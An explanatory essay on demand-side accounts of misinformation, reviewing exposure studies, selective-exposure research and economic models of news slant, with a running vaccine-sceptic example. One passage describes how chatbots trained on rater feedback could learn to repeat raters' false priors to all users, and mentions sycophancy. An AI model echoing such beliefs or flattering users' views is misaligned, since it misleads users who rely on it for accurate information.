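# Misinformation as Belief Expression: Demand-Side Accounts and What They Imply for Training AI on Human Feedback

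## What the demand-side view claims

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the people who spread it know it is false. Supply-side explanations of its spread focus on the people who produce it, the channels that distribute it and its power to persuade. The demand-side view is that people mostly seek, accept and pass on false content because it fits what they already think.

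Suppose a woman named Nora, who distrusts doctors, reads a false post claiming that a hospital hid several deaths caused by a new vaccine. She tells a pollster that she believes the post, forwards it to her friends and turns down the vaccine.

On the supply-side reading, Nora came across the post and believed it, which made her lose trust in the doctors who recommended the vaccine and stay away from the clinic. On the demand-side reading, her distrust came first, perhaps after a bad experience years ago. It led her to the kind of page that runs such stories, made the story easy to believe, and would have kept her from the clinic anyway. Both readings predict that people who have read the post will trust doctors less and vaccinate less, so we can't use that pattern to tell which is right. We would need to know what Nora thought before she read the post and what she would have done if she had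 never seen it.

The same gap appears in real cases, such as the false claims about the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine that the mainstream media amplified in the 1990s. The American Psychological Association (2024) links those claims to significant falls in vaccination, but adds that scholars have noted a lack of direct causal evidence.

### Beliefs, attitudes and priors

A 2023 survey of 150 experts, which the Pulitzer Center describes, found that they often disagreed about which content counts as "misinformation". Some writers reserve the word for falsehoods that people spread by accident and call the deliberate kind "disinformation". The wider sense, which covers both, suits Nora's case better because she cannot see what the post's author intended.

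A belief is a person's confidence that a factual claim is true, such as the claim that the vaccine killed patients at that hospital. A prior is the person's confidence in the claim before seeing the new content. An attitude is a standing evaluation of a person, group or thing, such as Nora's distrust of doctors. Beliefs and attitudes influence each other, but one can change without the other. If Nora learned that the hospital hid nothing, she might drop the belief and still distrust doctors as much as before.

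Invented numbers can illustrate the different things the post might have done. If Nora gave the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true before she read the post and 70 per cent afterwards, the post changed her belief. If she went from 70 to 85 per cent, it strengthened a belief she already held. If she stayed at 70 per cent but can now tell her sister why she is refusing the vaccine, it gave her a justification. If she privately stayed at 20 per cent but forwarded the post because all her friends are angry with the hospital, she used it to express an attitude. A pollster who asks her only once, after she has read the post, whether the story is true could hear "yes" in all four cases.

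### Four claims in one

People often state the demand-side view as a single thesis, that misinformation reflects attitudes more than it creates them. It contains four claims.

The *selection claim* is that people who see false content have mostly chosen it, or similar sources, because it fits their views. For example, Nora follows the page because it is hostile to doctors.

The *justification claim* is that false content mainly gives people reasons for what they already want to believe or do. Nora had made up her mind about the vaccine and wanted a way to defend her decision. People like her form a market for such reasons, and writers and broadcasters can earn money and standing by supplying them.

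The *expression claim* is that sharing or endorsing misinformation in front of others often shows an attitude or a loyalty rather than a sincere factual belief. Nora's "yes" to the pollster, for example, may mean little more than "I don't trust hospitals".

The *small-effect claim* is that exposure to false content changes few attitudes and little behaviour. On this view, Nora would have distrusted doctors and refused the vaccine even without the post.

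Evidence for one of these claims should not be taken as evidence for the rest. For example, the fact that a reader selected a post tells us little about its effect on her. Nora may have picked the page because it suited her, and the post may still have led her to cancel doctor's appointments that she used to grumble about but keep. Woolley and Joseff (2020) take roughly this view in *Demand for Deceit*. They trace the appetite for political disinformation partly to biases such as the search for agreeable information, and they also cite studies in which false information changed how audiences behaved. It is just as possible for there to be neither selection nor effect, as when a cousin sends Nora the post unasked and she reads it and forgets it.

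The claim that misinformation serves to justify what people already want to do and the claim that it has small effects are harder to reconcile than they seem. Suppose Nora wants to skip the vaccine but would be ashamed to do so without a reason she can give her husband. A post supplies the reason, and she skips the vaccine. The post served purely as a justification, but without it she would have gone to the clinic, unless she had another excuse available. The small-effect claim holds in her case only if she did.

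The expression claim can hold where the justification claim fails. Nora may forward the post as a jab at the hospital, for example, when she has no decision to defend. The expression claim can also fail where the selection claim holds, because someone who seeks out a hostile page may sincerely believe every word on it. Even a purely expressive share can do harm, since Nora's neighbour, who had no opinion of the hospital, may take the post as news and believe it.

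### From election panels to fake news

The demand-side view is much older than social media. During the 1940 presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of Columbia University studied how people in Erie County, Ohio, decided how to vote. Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)* describes their work as a panel study of 2,400 voters. In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. The resulting book, *The People's Choice*, has separate chapters on activation (the campaign brings out a leaning the voter already had), reinforcement and conversion.

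Conversion was rare. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) reported that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion among the Erie County respondents who were exposed to the campaign, and nine times as common in a later study of voters in Elmira in 1948. But Klapper described reinforcement as "constancy of opinion", so a voter who began and ended the campaign a Republican counts as reinforced whether the campaign strengthened her view, kept her from changing it or had no effect on her.

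The psychologist Leon Festinger supplied a motive in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). He started from the rumours that followed a 1934 earthquake in India, when people widely passed on predictions of even worse disasters. Festinger thought frightened people spread these stories because the stories justified a fear they already felt. From there he developed the theory that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting thoughts, so they look for information that fits and avoid information that would make the conflict worse. In his example, a smoker eagerly reads attacks on the research that links smoking to disease and avoids articles that praise it. Researchers call this selective exposure. By the same reasoning, once Nora has refused the vaccine, she would read about vaccine deaths and skip the safety trials.

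Klapper combined such findings into what became known as the limited-effects thesis. He argued that mass communication ordinarily works through other influences, which tend to make it reinforce existing attitudes. People choose what to read, notice and remember in line with their predispositions, and they belong to groups whose opinions they share and would suffer for abandoning. The media help to produce change mainly when those influences are absent or themselves favour change.

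This thesis was more modest than its reputation suggests. Klapper's argument about persuasion covered short campaigns and set aside slow processes such as the building of religious values. According to Papacharissi's summary, his 1960 book allowed for indirect and long-term effects. Klapper (1963) complained that yes-or-no questions about the media had kept researchers using simple cause-and-effect models they knew were inadequate.

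The sociologist Todd Gitlin later made this modesty the basis of an objection. In *Media Sociology*, he wrote that Lazarsfeld's school had searched for specific, measurable, short-term effects on individuals and had then concluded that the media matter little to public opinion. The objection applies to Nora. A study that begins the week before she reads the post will record her distrust as a prior, but it cannot show whether twenty years of hostile stories caused it.

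Fear of persuasion came back in 2016, when many commentators blamed lies on social media for the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025) describes the view that followed, which was that falsehoods are dangerous because they mislead people, and that the remedy is to correct them. Academic research grew too. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) counted 118 papers with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other catalogue data for 2011, and 3,380 for 2023. The philosopher Daniel Williams, in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, calls the public mood of these years an unprecedented panic.

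Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also trace part of this research to older memory experiments associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. In one, witnesses to a car accident who later heard that the cars had "smashed" together remembered broken glass, though there had been none. Such experiments show that false information can alter what people think they saw. But the experimenter gives the falsehood to people who did not choose it and have no stake in it, so the experiments leave out most of what a demand-side account is about.

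Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, stated the demand-side view in its most general form in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and accept a conflicting claim only if it comes with a good argument or from a source they trust. Advertising and propaganda seldom offer either, so audiences mostly accept the parts that fit their existing beliefs. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier applied this to vaccines. He said that in every society a few per cent of people staunchly oppose vaccination and another 10 to 20 per cent or more hesitate, and that this has been so since inoculation began in Britain. The reasons they give differ from place to place, and include that the vaccine will turn you into a cow, cause autism or make you sterile. Since the reluctance is there whichever story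 people tell, the stories can hardly be its main source.

That is good evidence that refusal does not depend on any one story, and it suggests that people can usually find an excuse. It is weaker evidence that stories make no difference. A range as wide as 10 to 20 per cent could hide a large effect in a particular country and year, and such an effect is what people feared with MMR.

Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi gathered the empirical evidence for the demand-side view in *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), a review of six misconceptions, three about how much false content circulates and three about how people receive it. The review includes all four demand-side claims. People mostly consume false content that they are predisposed to accept. Their misbeliefs are probably often after-the-fact rationalizations of attitudes such as distrust of institutions. They may share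 or "like" content to express outrage, show group membership or make a joke. Content aimed at people who already agree with it is unlikely to do much more than reinforce their views.

One of their examples shows that a falsehood can change what people believe without measurably changing how they intend to act. A survey followed people's views before and after the spread of the false rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim. More people believed the rumour afterwards, almost all of them already disposed to dislike Obama, but it had no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him.

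The review's most confident claims are about blatant fabrications. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi urge researchers to study subtler material, such as partisan outlets that use true information misleadingly, and the findings there may differ. In Scientific American, researchers describing their study in *Science* reported that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from reputable outlets, had nearly 50 times the impact on COVID vaccine hesitancy in the United States of content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Nora's post is a fabrication, but the small-effect claim would be harder to defend if she had read a true but misleading newspaper report instead.

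Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, grant that false content shapes the form a misbelief takes, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but deny that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs in both directions. This disagreement affects the choice of interventions. *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?* recommends working on the demand for misinformation, on trust in reliable sources and on democratic institutions, whereas a supply-side reader would start with the false content itself.

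### Raters have priors too

Developers of AI chatbots face a version of the same problem, because they commonly train their systems on human feedback. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from these choices to predict which answers raters will like, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In this basic form, the rater's judgement is the only check on whether an answer is true. Suppose Nora is a rater and prefers an answer that dwells on hidden vaccine deaths to one that calls the vaccine safe. The answer may have persuaded her, matched what she already believed, given her a reason she wanted, or let her side against doctors. The reward model learns from her choice without any information about her reason for it. If many raters share her prior beliefs, a chatbot could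 learn to repeat them to everyone, including users who never stated a view. This fault differs from sycophancy, in which an AI system endorses a user's view when it should correct it.

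## Who consumes false content and how they come to it

The selection claim is the easiest of the four to check because choices leave a record. A browser log can show that Nora opened the page about hidden vaccine deaths and which site she came from. But the claim is also that she opened the page because it fits her views, and the log doesn't record her reasons.

### How researchers count exposure

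Most studies of exposure rely on volunteers who let researchers log the web addresses they visit. The researchers compare each log with a list of sites known for publishing falsehoods. Many take their list from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. Sites that score below 60 usually count as unreliable.

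A list of untrustworthy sites rates publishers rather than individual articles, so it counts some sound articles as misinformation and misses some credulous ones. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, used a language model to classify the articles about election fraud that roughly 1,600 Americans opened around the 2020 election. On untrustworthy sites, 43 per cent of the views went to articles that questioned the false claims of widespread fraud at least a little. On trustworthy sites, 18 per cent went to articles that didn't question them at all.

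It also leaves out true but misleading reports in reputable newspapers. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on how people respond to fake news, reports that links flagged by fact-checkers drew 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links on Facebook in early 2021, or 0.3 per cent. The other 99.7 per cent included the misleading coverage of rare deaths, which had a far larger estimated impact on vaccine hesitancy.

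Browser logs also miss what people see in their feeds. While a person scrolls through Facebook, the address in her browser stays the same, so the log shows that she visited Facebook but not which posts she saw. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, point this out and add that browser logs leave out phone apps. The logs don't record private messages, television or politicians' speeches either.

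Researchers who can't get logs of what people read often count shares instead, since shares are public. But people don't share links in proportion to how often they read them. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a US study of Facebook links. Fake news sites received 7.0 per cent of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data.

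### Who visits untrustworthy sites

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, combined a survey with the web logs of 2,525 Americans from the last weeks of the 2016 campaign and the week after. They estimate that 44.3 per cent of adults opened at least one article on an untrustworthy site, and that such articles made up 5.9 per cent of online news reading. Untrustworthy conservative sites supplied 11.0 per cent of the news read by Trump supporters and 0.8 per cent of that read by Clinton supporters. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62 per cent of all visits to untrustworthy sites.

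This evidence strongly supports the selection claim for visits, but the support is weaker for visitors. More Clinton supporters opened an untrustworthy conservative site (27.7 per cent) than an untrustworthy liberal one (23.0 per cent), which is hard to explain by a preference for agreeable news. Guess and colleagues also divided their sample into tenths by how liberal or conservative people's reading habits were. In the two most conservative tenths, 59.6 and 84.0 per cent of people opened an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with between 31 and 48 per cent in each of the other eight. Since the tenths are the same size, more than 60 per cent of the people who opened such a site came from outside the most conservative fifth, though most of them read little there.

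Moore and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 with 1,151 Americans. They used a list of untrustworthy sites that was more than three times as long and added mobile browsing, and still found that only 26.2 per cent of adults opened such a site. Those who did made 22.8 visits on average, down from 32.1 in 2016. Visits to ordinary news sites held steady, so a general loss of interest in news doesn't explain the fall.

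The decline continued in 2024. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which followed 1,069 Americans, reports that fewer people visited untrustworthy sites than in 2020, but those who did went more often. AI-generated sites reached more people than before but made up a small fraction of the total. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Ross Dahlke, puts the share of people who visited such sites in 2024 at about 16 per cent.

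Some of this exposure may have moved to places the logs don't cover. Facebook preceded 15.1 per cent of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016, 5.6 per cent in 2020 and, according to Bruns, about 3 per cent most recently. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may increasingly read a headline in their feed without clicking on it, or see the same claims on TikTok and WhatsApp.

European fact-checkers have tried to measure what people see in feeds by rating individual posts and weighting them by views. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Misinformation made up about 20 per cent of what people saw on public-interest topics on TikTok, about 13 per cent on Facebook, 11 per cent on X, 8 per cent each on Instagram and YouTube, and 2 per cent on LinkedIn. A second round in October 2025 drew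 on about 3.3 million posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics (Science Feedback, 2026). Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* calls the two rounds consistent.

These percentages aren't comparable with the American ones. They exclude posts on other subjects, such as sport and music, so the share of a whole feed would be lower. Still, they suggest that an audience that looks very small in web logs can be considerably larger on the platforms where people now spend their time.

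### A few heavy consumers

Feeds can also differ greatly in how much fake news they contain. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and estimated each person's feed from the posts of the accounts that person followed. One per cent of this panel received 80 per cent of the exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1 per cent posted nearly 80 per cent of the links to them. For the rest of the panel, an average of 1.18 per cent of the political links in their feeds came from fake news sources. Nobody reads a whole feed, so these are potential exposures. If people saw 5 per cent of them, the average panel member saw about ten in the last month of the campaign.

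Studies of other platforms and periods agree on the general pattern:

| What people saw | Heaviest consumers | Their share of the exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sources on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of panel | 80% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% | Budak and colleagues |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, US, 2016–2019 | under 1% of Americans | 85% | Budak and colleagues |
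| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% | Budak and colleagues |

These numbers don't necessarily reflect partisan appetite. Grinberg and colleagues think it likely that many of their heaviest accounts were partly automated. People also differ greatly in how much news of any kind they read. Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón, in *The Puzzle of Misinformation*, tracked about 140,000 Americans through 2018 and found that 79 per cent never opened an unreliable page, while 1 per cent made 65.3 per cent of the visits to such pages. Visits to reliable news pages were also concentrated, with 1 per cent of the panel making 43.2 per cent of them. People who visited unreliable sites read more reliable news than others did, and from a wider ideological range. Some of them may come across unreliable pages simply because they read so much.

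People can also choose not to read about a claim. In the election-fraud data, Trump and Biden supporters read about the same amount of news, but Trump supporters opened an average of 18 articles about fraud and Biden supporters 33. The gap was widest for articles that challenged the fraud claims with evidence, of which Trump supporters opened 3.5 on average and Biden supporters 14.3. Fifty-two per cent of Trump supporters opened no article about fraud. Yet belief in widespread fraud remained common among Trump supporters for at least two years, so many of them probably got the belief from something other than web articles. The study's logs exclude social media and could not have captured Trump's speeches.

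### Choosing and being shown

A person who lands on a false page may have looked for it, or a platform may have shown it to her. Search engines allow a fairly clean comparison of the two, because researchers can record both the results shown and the result the user clicked. Robertson and colleagues (2023) did this for Google users during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) summarizes that study as finding that Google showed users a variety of sources and that users favoured those that matched their own views.

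Greene and colleagues examined roughly 14 billion pages of Bing search results in two samples. About 1 per cent of results linked to an unreliable site. They picked out searches for an unreliable site by name, such as "breitbart" typed to reach breitbart.com. These made up less than 2 per cent of searches but produced about 82 per cent of the clicks on unreliable sites. In one sample, people who searched by name went on to an unreliable site 93 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for everyone else.

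Bing, then, seldom introduces people to unreliable sites. Someone who searches for a site by name must have heard of it already, perhaps from a friend or another platform's recommendations. Greene and colleagues did not follow individuals over time and say they can't rule this out.

To examine the concern that YouTube's recommendations gradually lead ordinary viewers to extreme videos, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared viewers' logs with their earlier survey answers. Budak and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent of viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020. Those who did were more likely to have expressed strong sexist and racial resentment beforehand, and many subscribed to the channel or followed a link from a fringe site. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations pointed to such videos.

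Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of viewers' own choices from the effect of YouTube's algorithm. They trained bots on the viewing histories of real people, then had the bots follow YouTube's recommendations. The real people, who were free to choose, watched more partisan videos than the bots did, so for these viewers the recommendations were more moderate than their own choices.

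Two other findings in the review support this. When researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual algorithmic feed, although less from like-minded sources. And after the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because they went to similar sites. Budak and colleagues conclude from such evidence that most people see little false or extremist content, that a small fringe with strong motives sees most of it, and that audience demand matters more than algorithms in bringing it to them. They also reject the common inference that social media use causes a social problem when the two are merely correlated.

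YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019 in response to criticism, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before then. They also note that recommendations depend on what people watched earlier, which makes it hard to separate the effects of user demand from those of the algorithm.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an experiment with Twitter bots that had no political preferences and differed in the first account they followed. Almost 15 per cent of the links in the feeds of bots that started with Breitbart News came from low-credibility sources, far more than for bots that started in the centre or on the left. Each group had only three bots, but a person who follows one partisan account out of curiosity could plausibly end up with a similar feed.

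Facebook's role in 2016 is also hard to explain by demand alone. Among Clinton supporters, 16.5 per cent of those who used Facebook least visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 45.7 per cent of those who used it most. Heavy users may differ in other ways, such as how much they browse, but a greater liking for pro-Trump news is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Why a small audience can still matter

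A few partisans see most false content, and Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among these heaviest consumers. They therefore want platforms held accountable for this group's exposure in particular.

Moore and colleagues estimate that their 26.2 per cent still amounts to nearly 68 million Americans, who made 1.5 billion visits to untrustworthy sites during the 2020 election period. They add that fewer exposures could still have played a larger part in political violence, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which needed only a few thousand people.

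Some heavy consumers and sharers have audiences of their own. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024) found that 0.3 per cent of their Twitter panel shared 80 per cent of the fake news in 2020, and that their posts reached 5.2 per cent of the registered voters on the platform. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports that ten accounts posted 62 per cent of the links to low-credibility sources on Bluesky, though such links appeared in only about 0.08 per cent of posts on a typical day.

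Politicians reach even more people. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* estimates that untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9 per cent of the links that Republican politicians posted in 2016–2018 and 11.3 per cent in 2020–2022. For Democrats the share stayed below 1 per cent. When a politician repeats a story from such a site on television, millions of people may hear it without opening the site. The review's figure that fake news websites make up 0.1 per cent of Americans' media diet, television included, does not count such broadcasts as fake news. It adds television only to the total, so a falsehood on television makes the share smaller.

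Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, especially where reliable news outlets are scarce or the government restricts the press. Platforms put less work into those countries. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours tackling false or misleading content, only 13 per cent of them outside the United States. As of 2021, it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. Researchers do not yet know whether the American pattern of low average exposure and a small fringe eager for false content holds in most of the world.

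### Choice and motive

The selection claim fits the heaviest consumers of untrustworthy websites and extremist videos in the United States. They return often, search for sources by name and find replacements when a platform closes. The claim fits occasional visitors less well, and the studies of search and YouTube can't show how far it applies to people scrolling through TikTok.

The evidence on health is closest to Nora's case. HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age* reports that, in a study of 1,059 American adults, people who believed inaccurate health claims were more likely to come across low-credibility health content. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* adds that few visits to misleading health sites came from searches or social media, and that most people reached them by following one untrustworthy link after another.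 This fits the idea that Nora's views led her to the page, but earlier pages could also have given her those views, even if each click seemed like a free choice.

Even when someone visits a site deliberately, we can't tell why from the visit alone. Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, finds that older Americans consume and share more low-credibility content than younger people, although they often identify falsehoods correctly in surveys. Some readers of a dubious site presumably believe it, while others enjoy the outrage or want to know what the other side is reading. If Nora opens the hospital page every morning, she may be looking for proof that she was right to refuse the vaccine, or she may be frightened and checking for news about a vaccine she still half intends to take.

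## Why people choose content that agrees with them

Suppose Nora sees two headlines about a new vaccine. One says that hospitals hid deaths, and the other says that a large trial found it safe. She opens the first. She may have a taste for confirmation and enjoy being told she is right, much as a football fan enjoys reading about a win. Or she may want the truth and trust the first site more, because the second contradicts her prior beliefs about hospitals.

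Economists have built a model around each motive, and the two models disagree about what would change her choice.

### A taste for confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs and that newspapers can slant their reports to please them. A reader's satisfaction with a paper is

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic benefit of reading a newspaper and P is its price. The slant s is the gap between the data the newspaper received and the news n it printed, and b is the reader's belief. The number χ measures how much she dislikes slant, and φ how much she dislikes news that disagrees with her belief. A reader whose φ is zero only wants information, and newspapers that serve such readers don't slant their news.

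If φ is above zero and all readers share a belief, the most profitable report is a weighted average of the belief and the data, with a weight of φ/(χ + φ) on the belief. For example, if readers think the economy is growing by 4 per cent, the data show 1 per cent, and χ and φ are equal, the newspaper will give the impression of 2.5 per cent growth.

A newspaper can appeal to its readers' beliefs without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, each of which leaves out facts that don't fit its story. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", has a photograph of a long line for unemployment benefits. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", quotes an optimistic stock market strategist.

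In the model, a rival paper doesn't reduce slant. When readers share a belief, the second paper slants exactly as much as the first, and only the price falls. When readers disagree, competition increases the slant. A single paper aims at the average reader if beliefs aren't too far apart, but two papers move away from each other because the more they differ, the less they have to compete on price. If readers' beliefs run from −1 to 1, the papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers. So even when demand drives all the slant, we can't infer readers' beliefs from what they read. For example, the page Nora follows may be much more hostile to doctors than she is.

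Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that people like news that confirms their beliefs. They don't test this assumption, but they cite a range of psychological research to support it. Some of that research found that people consider information less credible when it contradicts their beliefs. That finding fits the other motive, a desire for accurate information, at least as well.

### Trust in sources that agree

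In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro model readers who want only the truth but don't know which sources are reliable. These readers have to judge a source partly by whether its reports seem plausible to them.

Suppose a reader thinks a source is equally likely to be perfect, meaning always correct, or a coin-flipper, which affirms or denies claims at random. She gives some claim a 0.8 chance of being true, so she expects a perfect source to affirm it with probability 0.8 and a coin-flipper with probability 0.5. If the source affirms the claim, her probability that the source is perfect rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. If the source denies the claim, that probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

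A second reader, who gives the claim a 0.2 chance, draws the opposite conclusions:

| Reader's prior in the claim | Chance the source is perfect if it affirms | Chance if it denies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Neither reader has made a mistake in reasoning. After the source affirms the claim, both believe it more, the first reader's belief rising from 0.8 to 0.92 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.43. But they now disagree about the source. If it goes on to affirm two more unrelated claims about which they differ in the same way, the first reader will think it 80 per cent likely to be perfect and the second 6 per cent. They will then consult different sources when they next want to know something.

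In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets want a reputation for accuracy, and they can earn one by telling readers what they already expect to hear. The resulting slant closely resembles the slant Mullainathan and Shleifer predict, but the remedies differ. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers later find out what was true, and they argue that competition between independent outlets can reduce it. In the worked example, a source that affirms a false claim can't be perfectly accurate, so its reputation collapses with both readers once the the claim is shown to be false.

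People seem to test news against what they already believe. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, asked Australians to send in examples of political misinformation they came across in the last week of the 2025 federal election campaign. Thirty-eight people sent 254 examples and explained their choices. The most common reason, given for 28 per cent of examples, was that the content contradicted what the person knew or had experienced. They chose another 22 per cent because the content seemed biased, and relied on a check with an outside source for only 4 per cent. Participants were surest of their judgement when the content contradicted their own knowledge.

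Participants' confidence that they could identify misinformation was often misplaced. One dismissed a television advertisement about falling disposable incomes as "false and wrong" because they believed the Labor government had managed the economy well, but the advertisement cited genuine OECD figures. Park and colleagues report that a professional fact-checker assessed 156 of the participants' examples and rated 37 per cent true, 24 per cent misleading and 10 per cent false. Misleading content also counts as misinformation, so participants were right more often than the 10 per cent figure suggests. The daily request for examples may also have led them to submit some they were unsure about, in which case the share rated true would overstate how often they mistook true content for misinformation.

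The diaries don't show whether these judgements were honest. The participant who rejected the income figures may have weighed them against a sincere belief about the economy, as the readers in the worked example do, or may have disliked what the figures implied and looked for a reason to reject them.

### When people want the news to be true

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found a way to distinguish trusting a report because it seems likely from trusting it because it is welcome. A person who expects crime to have risen has good reason to trust a report that it rose, so Thaler needed a message that the person considered no more likely than its opposite but would prefer to be true.

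He asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. Each person then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below that number. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. The person then estimated the chance that it came from True News.

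Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million people and reads that the answer is higher. True News would send this message if the answer was above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer was below 60. The Republican considers the two cases equally likely, so the message carries no information about its source. The same holds for a message that the answer is lower. Someone who only weighs evidence should trust both messages equally, and so should someone who is merely stubborn, since neither message agrees with the guess more than the other.

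In Thaler's experiment, people trusted a message that suited their party 9 percentage points more than one that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust was between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the result.

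The participants also trusted false messages on political topics 6 points more than true ones. Their first guesses tended to err in their party's direction, so true messages often contradicted that lean and false ones supported going further.

Thaler gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus if their estimates were accurate, so picking a pleasant but inaccurate answer could lose them money. When he let half of them guess again, they moved towards their party's position more often than away from it. This suggests they weren't only trying to make a political point, since they could have done that with their first guess.

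Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that people make a hasty first guess and reach a more partisan view when the second screen prompts them to reconsider. Thaler replies that they spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). But further thought could make people more partisan whichever message they read, so the similar times don't rule this explanation out.

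If Thaler's reading is right, taste and trust are less separate than in the two economic models, because what people want to be true affects which sources they consider reliable, perhaps without their noticing. But the effect is moderate. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a reader who reasons perfectly trusts an agreeing source 33 points more than a disagreeing one. A large gap in trust between Nora's favourite page and a medical journal therefore need not involve wishful thinking.

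### Would people choose less accurate news?

Thaler's participants judged messages they had not chosen. Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth ran a series of experiments on how people choose what to read. They changed what participants thought about an outlet's accuracy, then tested whether participants still wanted to read it.

*Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2020) describes an experiment based on a report about the 2017 Republican health plan. The report came from the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress non-partisan estimates of what legislation would do. It estimated that the plan would cut the deficit by $119 billion, which embarrassed Democrats, and leave 23 million more people uninsured, which embarrassed Republicans. Some participants learned that the *New York Times* had reported both figures. This led them to see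 the newspaper as less biased and of higher quality, but the share who wanted a free *Times* article on another subject fell by 3.5 percentage points, or 13 per cent. The fall came mainly from people who had expected the newspaper to leave out the figure that hurt their own side.

In a companion experiment, participants learned that CNN had misreported why the CIA removed a spy from Russia. They trusted CNN less afterwards but were no less likely to want one of its articles. This could be because they like news that confirms their beliefs or because they like dramatic news.

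A fact-checked newsletter provides a neater test, because readers who care only about accuracy should want it at least as much as the same newsletter without the checks. In *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021), Chopra, Haaland and Roth offered 8,399 Biden voters a weekly newsletter about Joe Biden's economic relief plan. For most of them, it contained the top stories from MSNBC, a liberal channel. Some also learned that the researchers would check each story and flag errors. This made the newsletter seem slightly more accurate but raised sign-ups by only 0.3 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

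The average hides two opposite reactions. Moderates wanted the newsletter more when it was fact-checked, and people with strong ideological views wanted it less. A simple model in the paper shows why this could happen. Let α be the value to a reader of learning the truth and β the pleasure of having a belief confirmed. Let q be the reader's confidence that the plan is good, and p the chance that a friendly outlet would praise it even if it were bad. Fact-checking then changes the value of the newsletter by

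(α − β)(1 − q)p

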